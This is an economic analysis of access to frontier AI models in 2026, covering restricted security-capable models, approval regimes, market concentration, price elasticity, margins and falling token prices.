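In late 2026 the restrictions apply more to particular abilities than to whole models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, available only to vetted organizations. Security teams can also apply to use advanced abilities on the less powerful Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. This suggests why permission may matter for longer than the idea of a head start implies. On one of Anthropic's security tests, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6 percent, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7 percent. As ordinary models pass a level of ability that once seemed exceptional, developers have to restrict that ability in more models or accept that it has spread.

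### Whether approved firms gain a commercial lead

Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, and Anthropic's best at programming as well as at security, so an approved firm could have gained more from it than safer software. The payments company Stripe tested Fable 5 before its release and reported that the model changed a 50-million-line program in one day, work that would have taken a team more than two months. Anthropic chose this example for its launch announcement, so it is probably not typical. But even much smaller gains would be valuable to a firm whose competitors had to wait nine weeks.

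Anthropic says the partners used Mythos Preview for defensive security. For most other work, their lead ended when Fable 5 went on sale. On a recent test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6. The objection is stronger for companies that sell security, because the restricted abilities are most of what makes the model worth buying for them. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners, while a small competitor had to serve its customers with a weaker model until it could get approval.

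The developer gets access first. Anthropic reported that its protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and that it is investigating strong candidates for nine of 14 targets. On the day it announced this, it began sending most outside biologists' questions to an older model. The restriction may have been sensible, but a developer that also works on drugs gains from delaying other researchers.

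### Whether selection favors large US organizations

All 11 launch partners were based in the United States, and most were among its largest companies. The June expansion extended access to other countries, mostly US allies. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, relaying press reports, names 14 countries, none in Africa or Latin America.

The best defense of this choice is that security work by a large software provider also protects people who have no access to the model. If Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, a clinic in Kenya that runs the software is safer once it installs the patch. When a developer can approve only 50 organizations, it is reasonable to start with those that have the most users. The argument is weaker for software that few others use. A regional bank may have an old payment system that no Glasswing partner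 maintains or has much reason to check for flaws.

The June 2 executive order addressed part of this problem by directing the government to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including powerful models where appropriate. But these are all US institutions. Anthropic has said it wants to reach many more countries. It has also donated $4 million to open-source security organizations, far less than the $100 million it promised in credits.

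### Whether firms can use safety to protect their market

Some of the safeguards that prevent misuse also protect the developer's business, most clearly the classifiers against distillation. Anthropic argues, correctly, that a copy of Fable could spread its abilities without its safeguards, but blocking copies also delays cheaper competitors. A rule that only approved customers may use certain abilities would be even harder on open-weight developers, who cannot choose their users once they have published a model.

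The companies' conduct in 2026 does not fit the claim that they simply used safety as an excuse for commercial decisions. One developer restricted a model, then nine weeks later sold the public a newer model of similar ability, with safeguards, for less than half the price. It would have had little reason to do this if safety were only an excuse to keep the first model exclusive. OpenAI objected to the approved list while using it. Amazon reported the bypass that led to Fable's removal from the market, although it was a major investor in Anthropic and lost sales of the model on its own cloud.

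The cost of testing is probably not a major barrier to other large developers. OpenAI used the equivalent of 700,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chip to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $1.4 million, a small fraction of the cost of developing a frontier model. A startup might have more trouble getting a decision from the government. Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school, who calls the government's approach a "backdoor licensing regime," and report critics' complaint that it has no published criteria and no way to appeal. Anthropic and OpenAI could negotiate with senior officials for weeks, but a small developer might run out of money before it got a decision.

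Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but only through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. The same rules would apply to every frontier developer. Such a law would make favoritism easier to detect, but it could still protect established companies if the requirements were expensive to meet or if only a few customers qualified.

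### What foreign users learned

A foreign customer could have lost access to Fable 5 on June 12 even if it had paid its bills and followed Anthropic's rules. The European Commission warned that US export controls "should not be discriminatory" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Some European lawmakers called the US government's power to cut off access a "kill switch," and French politicians urged more support for Mistral, the EU's leading developer.

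The interruption lasted 19 days and Opus 4.8 was available throughout, so a business that could switch models lost some quality but could keep working. But a foreign hospital or ministry planning to depend on a frontier model for years has to consider a longer interruption, especially since Lutnick kept the power to impose one. It could keep a second supplier or run an open-weight model as a precaution, but both cost money even if no government ever cuts it off again. US companies with foreign staff face a milder version of the problem. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality.

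### Exclusion by permission and exclusion by price

Price keeps far more people from using frontier models than safeguards and approval requirements do. Hundreds of millions of people use only free plans, which do not include a frontier model, while the safeguards on Fable 5 interrupted fewer than one in 20 of its users' sessions. Price also restricts use by degrees, since someone with $20 can still buy a couple of substantial tasks on Fable 5.2, whereas a security researcher without approval cannot buy any on Mythos 5.2.

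Price and approval rules also exclude different people. Students, small charities and people in poor countries are the least likely to be able to pay. Approval rules can exclude a well-funded foreign agency such as ENISA, or a skilled independent researcher with no organization to apply through. A small security firm in a poor country may face both barriers, and approval would be of little use to it without credits.

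People who are denied approval can still benefit from the restriction if approved users find and fix flaws in software that everyone runs. People who can't afford a model get no similar benefit, except to the extent that high prices fund better and cheaper models later. A public allowance like Frazier's would directly help people who can't afford a model, but a researcher without approval could spend the whole allowance on Fable and still be unable to use its restricted abilities. That researcher needs published approval criteria, a deadline for decisions and someone to appeal to.

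## Do few suppliers have the power to keep prices high?

The strongest models are too expensive for many people, so it matters why they cost what they do. A seller has market power if it can profitably keep its price above the competitive level. Korinek and Vipra expect the developers that survive today's competition to have this power. Defenders of selling to businesses first can reply that high prices may only recover development costs. If so, forcing prices down would leave less money for the next model. If developers charge much more than that, stronger competition could give more people access without slowing progress much.

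### Two estimates of concentration

Suppose four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market. The HHI is 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000, about the same as for 3.3 firms of equal size. Because shares are squared, the largest firm contributes 1,600 of the 3,000, more than half, with only 40 percent of sales. If the two smallest firms merged, the index would rise to 3,400.

Akimitsu calculates a concentration index of 1,149 for the use of frontier models, based on developers' shares of OpenRouter traffic on July 20, 2026. The largest developer had 19 percent, and every other developer had less than 16 percent. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) calculates an index of 2,086 for the first quarter of 2026, down from 4,558 three years earlier. Du calls this moderately concentrated, using 2,500 as the threshold for high concentration. US agencies lowered that threshold to 1,800 in 2023,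 so the market Du measures is still highly concentrated by the current standard.

Much of the difference comes from OpenAI. Du gives the company 34 percent of the market, which adds 1,156 points to the index, slightly more than Akimitsu's entire index. Du had no data on sales volumes and estimated market shares indirectly. Akimitsu used recorded traffic, but OpenRouter appeals to customers who want to switch between models, and a company that uses only OpenAI's models has little reason to pay OpenRouter's fee. The platform's data therefore probably understate concentration in the wider market. Market shares on OpenRouter also change quickly. Anthropic had 50 percent of the platform's tokens at its peak in early 2025, enough to put the index above 2,500.

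Counting tokens also hides differences in price. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. Customers paid an average of $1.96 per million tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $0.15 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. If these were the only two models and customers bought equal numbers of tokens from each, the HHI would be 5,000 by tokens but about 8,700 by revenue.

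Surveys of spending suggest a more concentrated market. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* cites a November 2025 survey of 495 US business decision-makers that put Anthropic's share of spending on language models at 40 percent. That share alone adds 1,600 to the concentration index, and one rival with 15 percent would take the index past 1,800. Menlo Ventures, which ran the survey, is an investor in Anthropic, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

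### Which market matters

A concentration index means little if it covers products that buyers would not substitute for one another. To decide which products belong in a market, US agencies ask whether a single company that owned all of them could profitably raise the price by about 5 percent. Suppose one company owned all frontier models and kept 75 cents of every dollar of sales after the cost of serving customers. A 5 percent increase would raise its profit only if it lost less than 6.25 percent of its sales. If it would lose more than that to older or open-weight models, those models belong in the same market.

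Suppliers' power to keep prices high probably depends on the task. Demirer and colleagues measured the capability of the models that customers chose, using an index that combines eight benchmarks. In late 2025 the best model scored just over 0.7. The models chosen for programming averaged 0.51, and those chosen for translation averaged 0.32. Someone who needs a translation can choose among hundreds of models, while someone with a hard programming task may have only a few. If frontier models are a separate market supplied only by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, its concentration index (HHI) is at least 3,333, the value for three equal firms. After the price cuts of autumn 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 cost the same as each other per input token and per output token. The equal prices could result from close competition, or from two sellers having learned not to undercut each other.

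A government that fears losing access cares more about suppliers' nationality. OpenRouter's traffic in July 2026 had a concentration index of about 5,400 when measured by country, because Chinese models had about two thirds of the traffic and American models had nearly all the rest. A buyer that cannot use Chinese models can choose only from the remaining third. A non-Chinese developer with 15 percent of all traffic would have 44 percent of that smaller market.

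Even in a correctly defined market, concentration is a poor guide to price. Demirer and colleagues calculated that the HHI in 2025 was close to 8,000 for translation and between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing. Yet translation customers paid $0.17 per million input tokens, while customers working on search engine optimization paid $1.40. The leading translation model had most of the business but apparently little power over price, probably because many other models could do the work if its price rose.

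### Entry and turnover

Demirer and colleagues used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. They collected daily prices and token counts for hundreds of models from OpenRouter's public pages. OpenRouter's customers were mostly app developers, many of them at startups, and nearly half of its tokens in late 2025 went to programming. The Azure records cover individual firms' use from July 2023 to June 2025. Azure's customers are probably larger and more established, but nearly all the closed models they could buy there were OpenAI's. Neither source covers consumer products such as ChatGPT.

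Many firms entered the market rapidly in 2025, but hardly any began selling closed models, the kind whose prices are in dispute. The number of models that had ever appeared on OpenRouter rose from 253 in January to 651 in December, and the number of developers rose from 43 to 85. The number of companies running models for customers rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 a year later. New firms could easily start running someone else's model, and many could afford to publish one of their own. But 75 of the 85 developers published open-weight models, and the number selling closed models had stayed at ten since April.

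Inside that group, the lead changed often. The ten most popular models in December 2025 processed about 60 percent of OpenRouter's tokens, and none of them had existed in February. The leading developer changed less often than the leading model, but Anthropic, Google and xAI each held first place at some point in the year. A leader that expects to lose its position within months has less power than its share suggests, but it may also have more reason to charge a high price while it can.

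In 2026 three of the four researchers published a new version, based only on OpenRouter data, in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Demirer and colleagues repeat that entry has been fast, leaders change often and no model dominates every use.

### What the open-weight discount shows

In a study of 152 models, Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones of equal measured capability. The estimate ranges from 85 to 91 percent depending on which other characteristics they hold constant, such as the developer and the model's age.

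Inferring from a 90 percent discount on an open-weight model that 90 percent of the equivalent closed model's price is margin requires two assumptions: that the models cost the same to run, and that sellers of the open-weight model charge only their costs. Neither is safe. The closed model may be larger and more expensive to run, or better in ways that benchmarks don't measure. Customers may also pay for support, privacy or a familiar brand. These are real benefits, but they can still let a seller keep prices high if rivals find them hard to match.

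The prices of closed models also change less often. Weighted by use, closed-model prices changed in 0.9 percent of weeks and open-weight prices in 10.5 percent. At those rates, a closed model's price would change about once every two years and an open-weight model's about every ten weeks. Developers of closed models usually kept the launch price until they released a successor, often at the same price. Such stable prices are consistent with market power, although a developer that competes by releasing better models may see no need to cut the price of an old one.

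Open-weight models had less than half of the market in 2025 despite their discount. Demirer and colleagues state in their introduction that the models' share of tokens stayed below 30 percent, but their weekly data show it rising from 25 percent in January to 45 percent in August, then falling back to 25 percent in December. The fall followed the release of Grok Code Fast 1, a closed model that xAI subsidized and that one popular coding app offered for free.

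Chinese open-weight models had reached a two-thirds share by July 2026, which suggests that buyers respond to a large price difference once the cheaper models are good enough. But the closed developers may have lost little revenue. If open-weight models sold 66 percent of tokens at a tenth of the price of the rest, they would collect 16 percent of the revenue.

### How much buyers respond to price

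Price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price changes by one percent. A seller has more power when its elasticity is small, because it loses fewer customers by raising the price. Two studies of OpenRouter found very different elasticities.

| Comparison | Extra use associated with a 10% lower price |
|---|---|
| Different models (Aubakirova and colleagues) | 0.5–0.7% |
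| Sellers of open-weight models, ignoring which model they sell (Demirer and colleagues) | about 5.5% |
| Sellers of the same open-weight model on the same day (Demirer and colleagues) | about 11% |

Aubakirova and colleagues compared the prices of different models with their usage and concluded that demand responds little to price and that closed developers have pricing power for important tasks. But expensive models are usually better, and their quality attracts customers who would otherwise be put off by the price. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, cost 13 times as much per token as Gemini 2.0 Flash but processed about 1.5 times as many tokens. The comparison shows that many customers will pay more for a better model, but not how many Anthropic would lose if it raised that model's price by 10 percent.

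Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing companies that sell the same open-weight model. Their preferred estimate, from more than 32,000 daily observations, is an elasticity of 1.11. When they ignored which model each company sold, the estimate fell to 0.55, which suggests that differences in quality can hide much of the effect of price.

Even an elasticity of 1.11 is surprisingly low for companies that sell the same product. A seller maximizes its short-run profit when its margin, as a share of the price, equals one divided by the elasticity. At an elasticity of 1.11, that margin is 90 percent. Allowing for statistical error, the true elasticity could be as high as about 1.5, which still implies a margin of about 65 percent. A company competing with 20 others to run the same model could hardly keep such a margin for long.

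More likely, many customers take longer than a day to notice a lower price and act on it. Sellers also differ in speed and reliability. OpenRouter's software chooses the seller for some customers, so the estimate partly measures the software's rules. Companies charge widely different prices for the same open-weight model, which also suggests that buyers do not shop around much from day to day.

Neither study measures how buyers respond when prices fall across the whole market. Demirer and colleagues reason that this response must be weaker than the response to a single seller's price cut, because a customer who switches sellers adds nothing to total use. If the elasticity for the whole market is below one, a general price cut reduces total spending on tokens, so developers as a group would lose revenue from a price war. Over several years the response could be much stronger, as firms find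 new uses for cheap models. According to a passage from the journal version, quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, firms also respond to falling prices by upgrading to more capable models instead of simply paying less.

Neither study gives the share of Claude customers who would leave if Anthropic alone raised its prices, which would be the most useful figure for judging frontier developers' power over prices. That share is hard to estimate because the prices of closed models rarely change and almost every seller of a closed model charges the same price for it.

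### Whether firms switch

Most firms rely on one model at a time. In mid-2023, more than three quarters of the Azure customers in the study by Demirer and colleagues used only one model in a given month. Two years later, slightly more than half did. Most firms that used several still gave one model more than 90 percent of their work, which suggests they were mainly trying out the others. The Azure records would not include Claude purchases made elsewhere, so they probably overstate reliance on a single developer.

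Customers who rely on one model can still switch to another. When GPT-4o appeared in May 2024, the share of Azure customers using the two most popular older models fell immediately. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter dropped almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. Customers changed models within days but stayed with Anthropic, so customers can switch models quickly and still be considerably loyal to a developer.

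That loyalty may have allowed Anthropic to charge more. Fradkin (2025) points out in *Demand for LLMs* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25. Claude remained more popular even though it scored 60.4 percent on a programming benchmark and Gemini scored 72.9. Some programmers may have preferred Claude's work or used tools designed around it. Economists call it horizontal differentiation when buyers disagree about which product is better even at the same price. It lets a seller charge more than its costs without having the best model. However, Google had limited the use of early versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may explain part of Claude's lead.

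Other releases brought in new use instead of taking it from rivals. Use of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok Code Fast 1 grew rapidly without a visible fall in the use of other leading models. Fradkin also found that two popular coding apps, Cline and Roo Code, each sent substantial work to several developers' models. A programmer using such an app can change models without changing tools, which should limit what any model developer can charge.

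Aubakirova and colleagues see stronger evidence of lock-in. About 40 percent of the people who first used Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using the same model in the fifth month. People who started later left sooner. The researchers think the early users had found the first model that could do a particular job and then built their systems around it. But about 60 percent of even these users had left by the fifth month, and those who stayed may have done so because nothing better had appeared, not because switching was expensive.

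### Margins when development is expensive

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. It would be the most direct evidence of how far prices exceed the cost of inference, but the public figures are poor. OpenAI is privately held and does not have to publish its accounts. Its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 exceeded its revenue, but that loss includes the cost of research and training, so it does not show what OpenAI earns on each token.

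Anthropic, which has published more, spent 48 percent of its revenue on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and 58 percent in the third. Sacra warns that these figures do not establish a gross margin because they include more than the compute used to serve customers. The table shows what the margin would be if different shares of the spending went to serving customers. It leaves out other costs of sales, such as payments to cloud companies that resell the models.

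| Share of compute spending used to serve customers | Margin, second quarter | Margin, third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 88% | 85% |
| 50% | 76% | 71% |
| 75% | 64% | 56% |
| 100% | 52% | 42% |

In *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, Palazzolo puts the company's margin much higher than these totals suggest. If the 85 percent is a gross margin, only about 26 to 31 percent of compute spending in those two quarters can have gone to serving customers.

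Even a high gross margin would not prove market power, because a developer with one may be earning no profit overall. The leading developer in the earlier example needed $5 per million tokens to cover development and $3 for inference, so it breaks even at $8, with a gross margin of 63 percent. If every second model fails, revenue from each successful model must also cover the development of a failed one, which raises the break-even price to $13 and the gross margin at that price to 77 percent.

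A high market share can be misleading in the same way. If two such developers evenly split a market of 2,000 trillion tokens at $8 per million, neither makes a profit. The HHI is 5,000, but a third developer would lose money by entering at that price. Market power here means earning more than enough to cover development, failed models and the risk investors took.

By that stricter standard, Anthropic's profits were modest in the first half of 2026. Tully calculates an adjusted operating margin of 10 percent, before counting employees' pay in shares. Low profits do not prove a lack of pricing power, because a company that can charge high prices may spend the proceeds on building its next model sooner. Its customers would still pay the high price.

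Development costs also only partly explain prices. Du found that a model that cost ten times as much to train sold for about 2.7 times as much per token, but the sample had only 18 models, and the relationship was much weaker once Du allowed for differences between sellers. A developer has already spent the money on training when it sets its price, so it will charge what customers are willing to pay, whether or not that covers the cost of training.

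### Where pricing power appears and how long it lasts

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are the clearest case of competition bringing down a high price. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1 in late 2024. In early 2025 DeepSeek offered R1, an open-weight reasoning model, for $0.55, so customers no longer had to pay OpenAI's price for similar work. Du argues that the gap reflected market power, because no firm could have sold reasoning so cheaply if it were inherently expensive. The gap alone doesn't establish this, since R1 may have been cheaper to run than o1.

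The premium returned within months. In the second quarter of 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost $10, about 23 times the average for models without reasoning. Competition had lowered the price of one level of ability, but OpenAI could again charge more for the next. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind in early 2026, which suggests that such an advantage might last about that long. Customers who trust a developer, or have built their tools around its models, may keep paying the premium for longer.

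A developer that releases a better model every few months can keep charging a premium, because each new model arrives before the premium on the last one disappears. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models, which fits this pattern. Pricing power therefore seems strongest for the newest models and the most demanding business work, especially programming. It is weakest for translation and other tasks that many models do well. A small charity may have many cheap models available and still face a high price for the one that could do its hardest task.

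It is unclear whether that high price is excessive, because it could be just enough to pay for development. To find out, a regulator would need each developer's revenue and inference costs by model, its spending on research, training and failed models, and records of individual customers' purchases across developers. The regulator could start with the 19 days in June 2026 when nobody could buy Claude Fable 5. Anthropic probably has considerable power over price if most of the model's customers moved to other Anthropic models and returned on July 1, but much less if they moved to OpenAI or an open-weight model and stayed there. Researchers could also study how customers responded when OpenAI charged twice as much for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-5.4, if they can separate the effect of the higher price from that of the better model.

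## Do falling prices reach the strongest models?

A high price for the newest model excludes fewer people if the price soon falls. AI has become cheaper very quickly, yet many companies spend more on it every year. Both can happen because "the price of AI" may mean the price of a fixed capability (such as a given score on a science exam), the price per token of the newest top model, or the price of a finished task.

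The price of a fixed capability falls whenever someone offers a cheaper model that does the same work. The newest top model is a different product every few months, so its price need not fall. The price of a finished task also depends on how many tokens it takes. Watkins (2026) gives an example in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*. If a unit of AI work cost $1 last year and costs 10 cents now, but a job that used to take one unit now takes 50, the bill for the job rises from $1 to $5.

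Jobs use more tokens mainly because of agents. Watkins cites an estimate that agents use five to 30 times as many tokens as a standard chatbot exchange, and a study of programming tasks that put the ratio at about 1,000. At Uber, 5,000 engineers adopted a coding agent that cost $500 to $2,000 per engineer per month, or $2.5 million to $10 million a month in total.

Total spending can grow while prices fall. Woolf reports that by October 2026 the average cost per token on Vercel, a service that connects customers to many models, was 43 percent of its April level, while total spending had increased. Customers must have bought more than 2.3 times as many tokens as in April. Some probably also moved to cheaper models, which lowers the average even if no seller changes a price.

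A bigger bill does not mean worse access if the buyer gets more for it. Uber's engineers presumably used agents for work they would never have given to a chatbot. The problem is for people on a fixed budget, who can afford increasing use of last year's models but perhaps no additional use of the newest ones.

### The March 2026 study of token prices

Du calculates that the price of input tokens fell 600-fold, from $60 per million for OpenAI's GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. That is about fourfold a year. GPT-3 was OpenAI's top model and Flash was one of the cheapest on the market, so the comparison is a poor guide to the price of the best model at either date. It probably understates how far the price of a fixed capability fell, because Flash was much better than GPT-3.

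Du sorted 60 list prices into three tiers and fitted a constant rate of decline to each. Prices fell by 47 percent a year in the economy tier, 36 percent in the middle tier and 18 percent in the flagship tier. The flagship estimate is very unreliable, because date explains only 3 percent of the variation among the 12 prices in that tier. Du warns that the gains from cheaper AI may stay in the economy tier while advanced reasoning, at $10 to $30 per million tokens, remains too expensive for all but the richest users.

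Du's method cannot fully support this warning, because it defines a flagship as a model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens. If a developer sold its best model for $4, the model would drop out of the flagship tier instead of lowering the tier's price. Du also applies the definition inconsistently, listing GPT-4 as a flagship but using its $30 price as the start of the middle tier's decline. List prices for input also exclude the prices of cache reads and output, and don't account for the number of tokens a task needs.

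OpenAI's prices are better evidence for the warning because they don't depend on how anyone sorts models into tiers. The table lists the launch prices of several of the company's most capable models.

| Model | Date | Input, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | $60 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $5 |
| o1 | Late 2024 | $15 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | $75 |
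| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | $5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8 |

The price fell steeply until 2024 and has gone up and down since. Other developers' prices have moved differently. In May 2026 the investor Tunguz (2026) calculated that Google's prices were tripling each year, while Anthropic had lowered the price of its most powerful models.

Du also found a 200-fold difference in price between models from a single company, and argues that this is at least ten times the difference in what they cost to run. That may be right, but Du had no data on running costs. In late 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra costs 80 times as much per input token as GPT-6 Luna.

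### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

The latest estimate is from Epoch AI. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) measured the cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by an average of 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The price of Du's economy tier fell more slowly, by 47 percent in a year, mainly because Du tracked whatever cheap models were on sale, even as those models improved, while Roodman held quality constant.

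Roodman's figure is the cost of the cheapest model that reaches a given score, including all the tokens it uses. For example, a version of OpenAI's o3 from January 2025 cost about 30 cents per question to score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that GPT-5.6 Luna scored roughly the same in mid-2026 for $0.0004 per question, about 725 times less. At the average rate, the cost would have fallen about 47-fold over those 18 months, so this example is far from typical.

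Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, compare the average rate of decline in AI prices to the price of a new car dropping from $50,000 to $296 in two years. They find no other major technology, including electricity, computing and DNA sequencing, that got cheaper so fast. But the comparison holds quality fixed, so it does not show what the newest models will cost.

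Epoch AI's earlier estimates varied widely. In March 2025 it put the fall in prices at between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. That study used the price per token, which can mislead when one model needs many more tokens than another. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gave a rough figure of five- to tenfold a year. In one of its examples, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December to reach the same score, but its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only threefold.

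Even a fivefold price drop each year is fast, but benchmarks may overstate how good the cheap models are. Many small models are made by distillation, and Epoch AI notes that such models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and tend to be brittle elsewhere. A business that replaced an expensive model with a cheap one that had the same score could see more failures on real work.

Much of the price decline for a fixed capability comes from the use of smaller models. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, forecasts that running a model with 1 trillion parameters will cost providers over 90 percent less in 2030 than in 2025. That is a decline of about 1.6-fold a year for a model of fixed size, far slower than the 13-fold annual decline for a fixed capability. If the strongest models remain very large, their costs will fall only at the slower rate. Gartner does not expect cheaper tokens to make frontier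 AI available to everyone.

### The price cuts of June to November 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices repeatedly from late July 2026. The table shows how much the agent task from the opening section would cost after each change. The task reads 10 million cached tokens, takes in 0.3 million new ones and generates 0.1 million. The prices up to September come from the announcements in Woolf's timeline. These costs exclude the fee for storing text in the cache.

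| Date in 2026 | Change | Bill for the task |
|---|---|---|
| July 30 | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.90 → $0.38 |
| August 21 | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Sol for three months | $9.50 → $7.20 |
| September 1 | Anthropic follows Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 | $18.00 → $10.50 |
| September 22 | OpenAI follows GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-6 Luna | $0.38 → $0.18 |
| September 22 | OpenAI follows GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Sol | $7.20 → $3.60 |
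| September 22 | Anthropic follows Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 | $9.00 → $5.20 |
| September 29 | OpenAI follows GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol | $3.60 → $2.60 |
| November 9 | Anthropic follows Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 | $10.50 → $8.40 |
| November | OpenAI follows GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra | $18.00 → $10.40 |

In September Anthropic cut only Fable's price for cache reads, from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens, as TechSpot reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1, cuts cached token pricing by 75%* (2026). Woolf estimates that this lowers the cost of using the model by 70 to 75 percent, reasoning that cache reads make up 96 to 99 percent of spending. In the task above, cache reads are 96 percent of the tokens but only 56 percent of the bill, so the bill falls by 42 percent. Anthropic claimed a reduction of "up to 45%." In November the company cut its input and output prices by a fifth, as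 Franzen reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and Vonk's *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (2026) records the same reduction for cache reads.

Prices fell for the strongest models too, but they fell most for the weakest. Between June and November, the cost of the task fell by 91 percent on Luna, 73 percent on Sol and 53 percent on Fable. The task cost about nine times as much on Fable as on Luna in June and 47 times as much in November, although the gap in dollars shrank from $16.10 to $8.22.

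Buyers who could settle for a model just below the strongest gained more. Woolf found GPT-6.1 Sol comparable to GPT-6 Astra, which had come out 26 days earlier and cost nearly seven times as much for the same task. Woolf also considers Opus 5.5 better than Fable 5.1, though it came out three weeks later and costs about half as much. These are one programmer's judgments, but if they are even roughly right, cheaper models matched the most expensive ones on many programming jobs in less than a month.

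A lower API price does not necessarily give subscribers more use. *Two Meters* (paddo, 2026) points out that Anthropic's cheaper cache reads applied to usage billed by the token, which excludes subscriptions. Two days after the release, Max plan users were complaining on Reddit that Fable 5.1 used up a five-hour allowance in as little as 15 to 20 minutes, though people who complain are not a representative sample.

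### What drove the cuts

Woolf attributes the timing to rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic, whose customers can easily switch models. Both released cheaper models on September 22. A week later, OpenAI halved the price of cache reads on Sol to 5 percent of the input price, matching the ratio Anthropic had just introduced with Opus 5.5. In 2025, by contrast, developers of closed models seldom changed prices between releases.

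Some of the models also cost less to run. Anthropic stated that Opus 5.5 needs less compute than Opus 5 and that the price reflects this. One way to save compute is a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the model runs for each token. Du gives the example of a DeepSeek model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, which reduces the computation about 18-fold.

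Du concludes that software improvements account for almost all of the fall in prices since 2020 and hardware for none of it. But Du attributed to software whatever hardware could not explain, so software's share includes any reduction in profit margins. *The Price of Progress* (2025) handles this problem better by using the prices of open-weight models, where competition leaves less room for margins to shrink, and then dividing out the fall in hardware prices.

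Competition from open-weight models probably explains why the cheapest models got the deepest cuts. In April, DeepSeek had released V4 Flash at $0.14 for input, $0.28 for output and $0.0028 for cache reads. The agent task costs about $0.10 at those prices. Luna cost 19 times as much at its June price. Woolf reads a chart that OpenAI published with its July cut as showing that, without the cut, Luna would have offered worse value than the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, and Mills (2026) reports in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* that it became the most used model on OpenRouter.

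OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 percent 34 days after announcing the model. If the cost of running Luna had not changed and the new price still covered it, at least 80 percent of the original price was margin. OpenAI may instead have greatly reduced that cost in those five weeks, or decided to sell at a loss.

Whether prices stay low depends on why they fell. Savings in compute are permanent, but a company that sells at a loss has to stop eventually. So far the discounts have lasted. Anthropic had planned to raise the price of its mid-range Sonnet 5 after a launch period but made the lower price permanent in August. OpenAI's three-month discount on GPT-5.6 Sol had two months left when the company released a successor at half the discounted price.

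### Why equal tokens do not mean equal results

List prices understate the cost of using a cheap model if it needs more attempts. Suppose Fable 5.2 completes the agent task correctly 90 percent of the time and Luna 20 percent. Luna then needs five attempts on average, so a correct result costs $0.90, compared with $9.33 on Fable. If a person paid $30 an hour also spends five minutes checking each attempt, which adds $2.50 per attempt, the average cost of a correct result rises to $13.40 on Luna and $12.11 on Fable. Where software can check the results, as it sometimes can in programming, Luna remains far cheaper.

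The number of tokens needed for a task also varies between models, and between runs of the same model. Watkins cites a finding that the same programming task could take up to 30 times as many tokens in one run as in another, and that models underestimated how many they would need. Fable 5.2 costs only about three times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol for the same number of tokens, so the variation between runs can affect the cost of a task more than the choice between these models. A large company can average this out over thousands of tasks, but a student with $20 may spend it all on one unusually long run.

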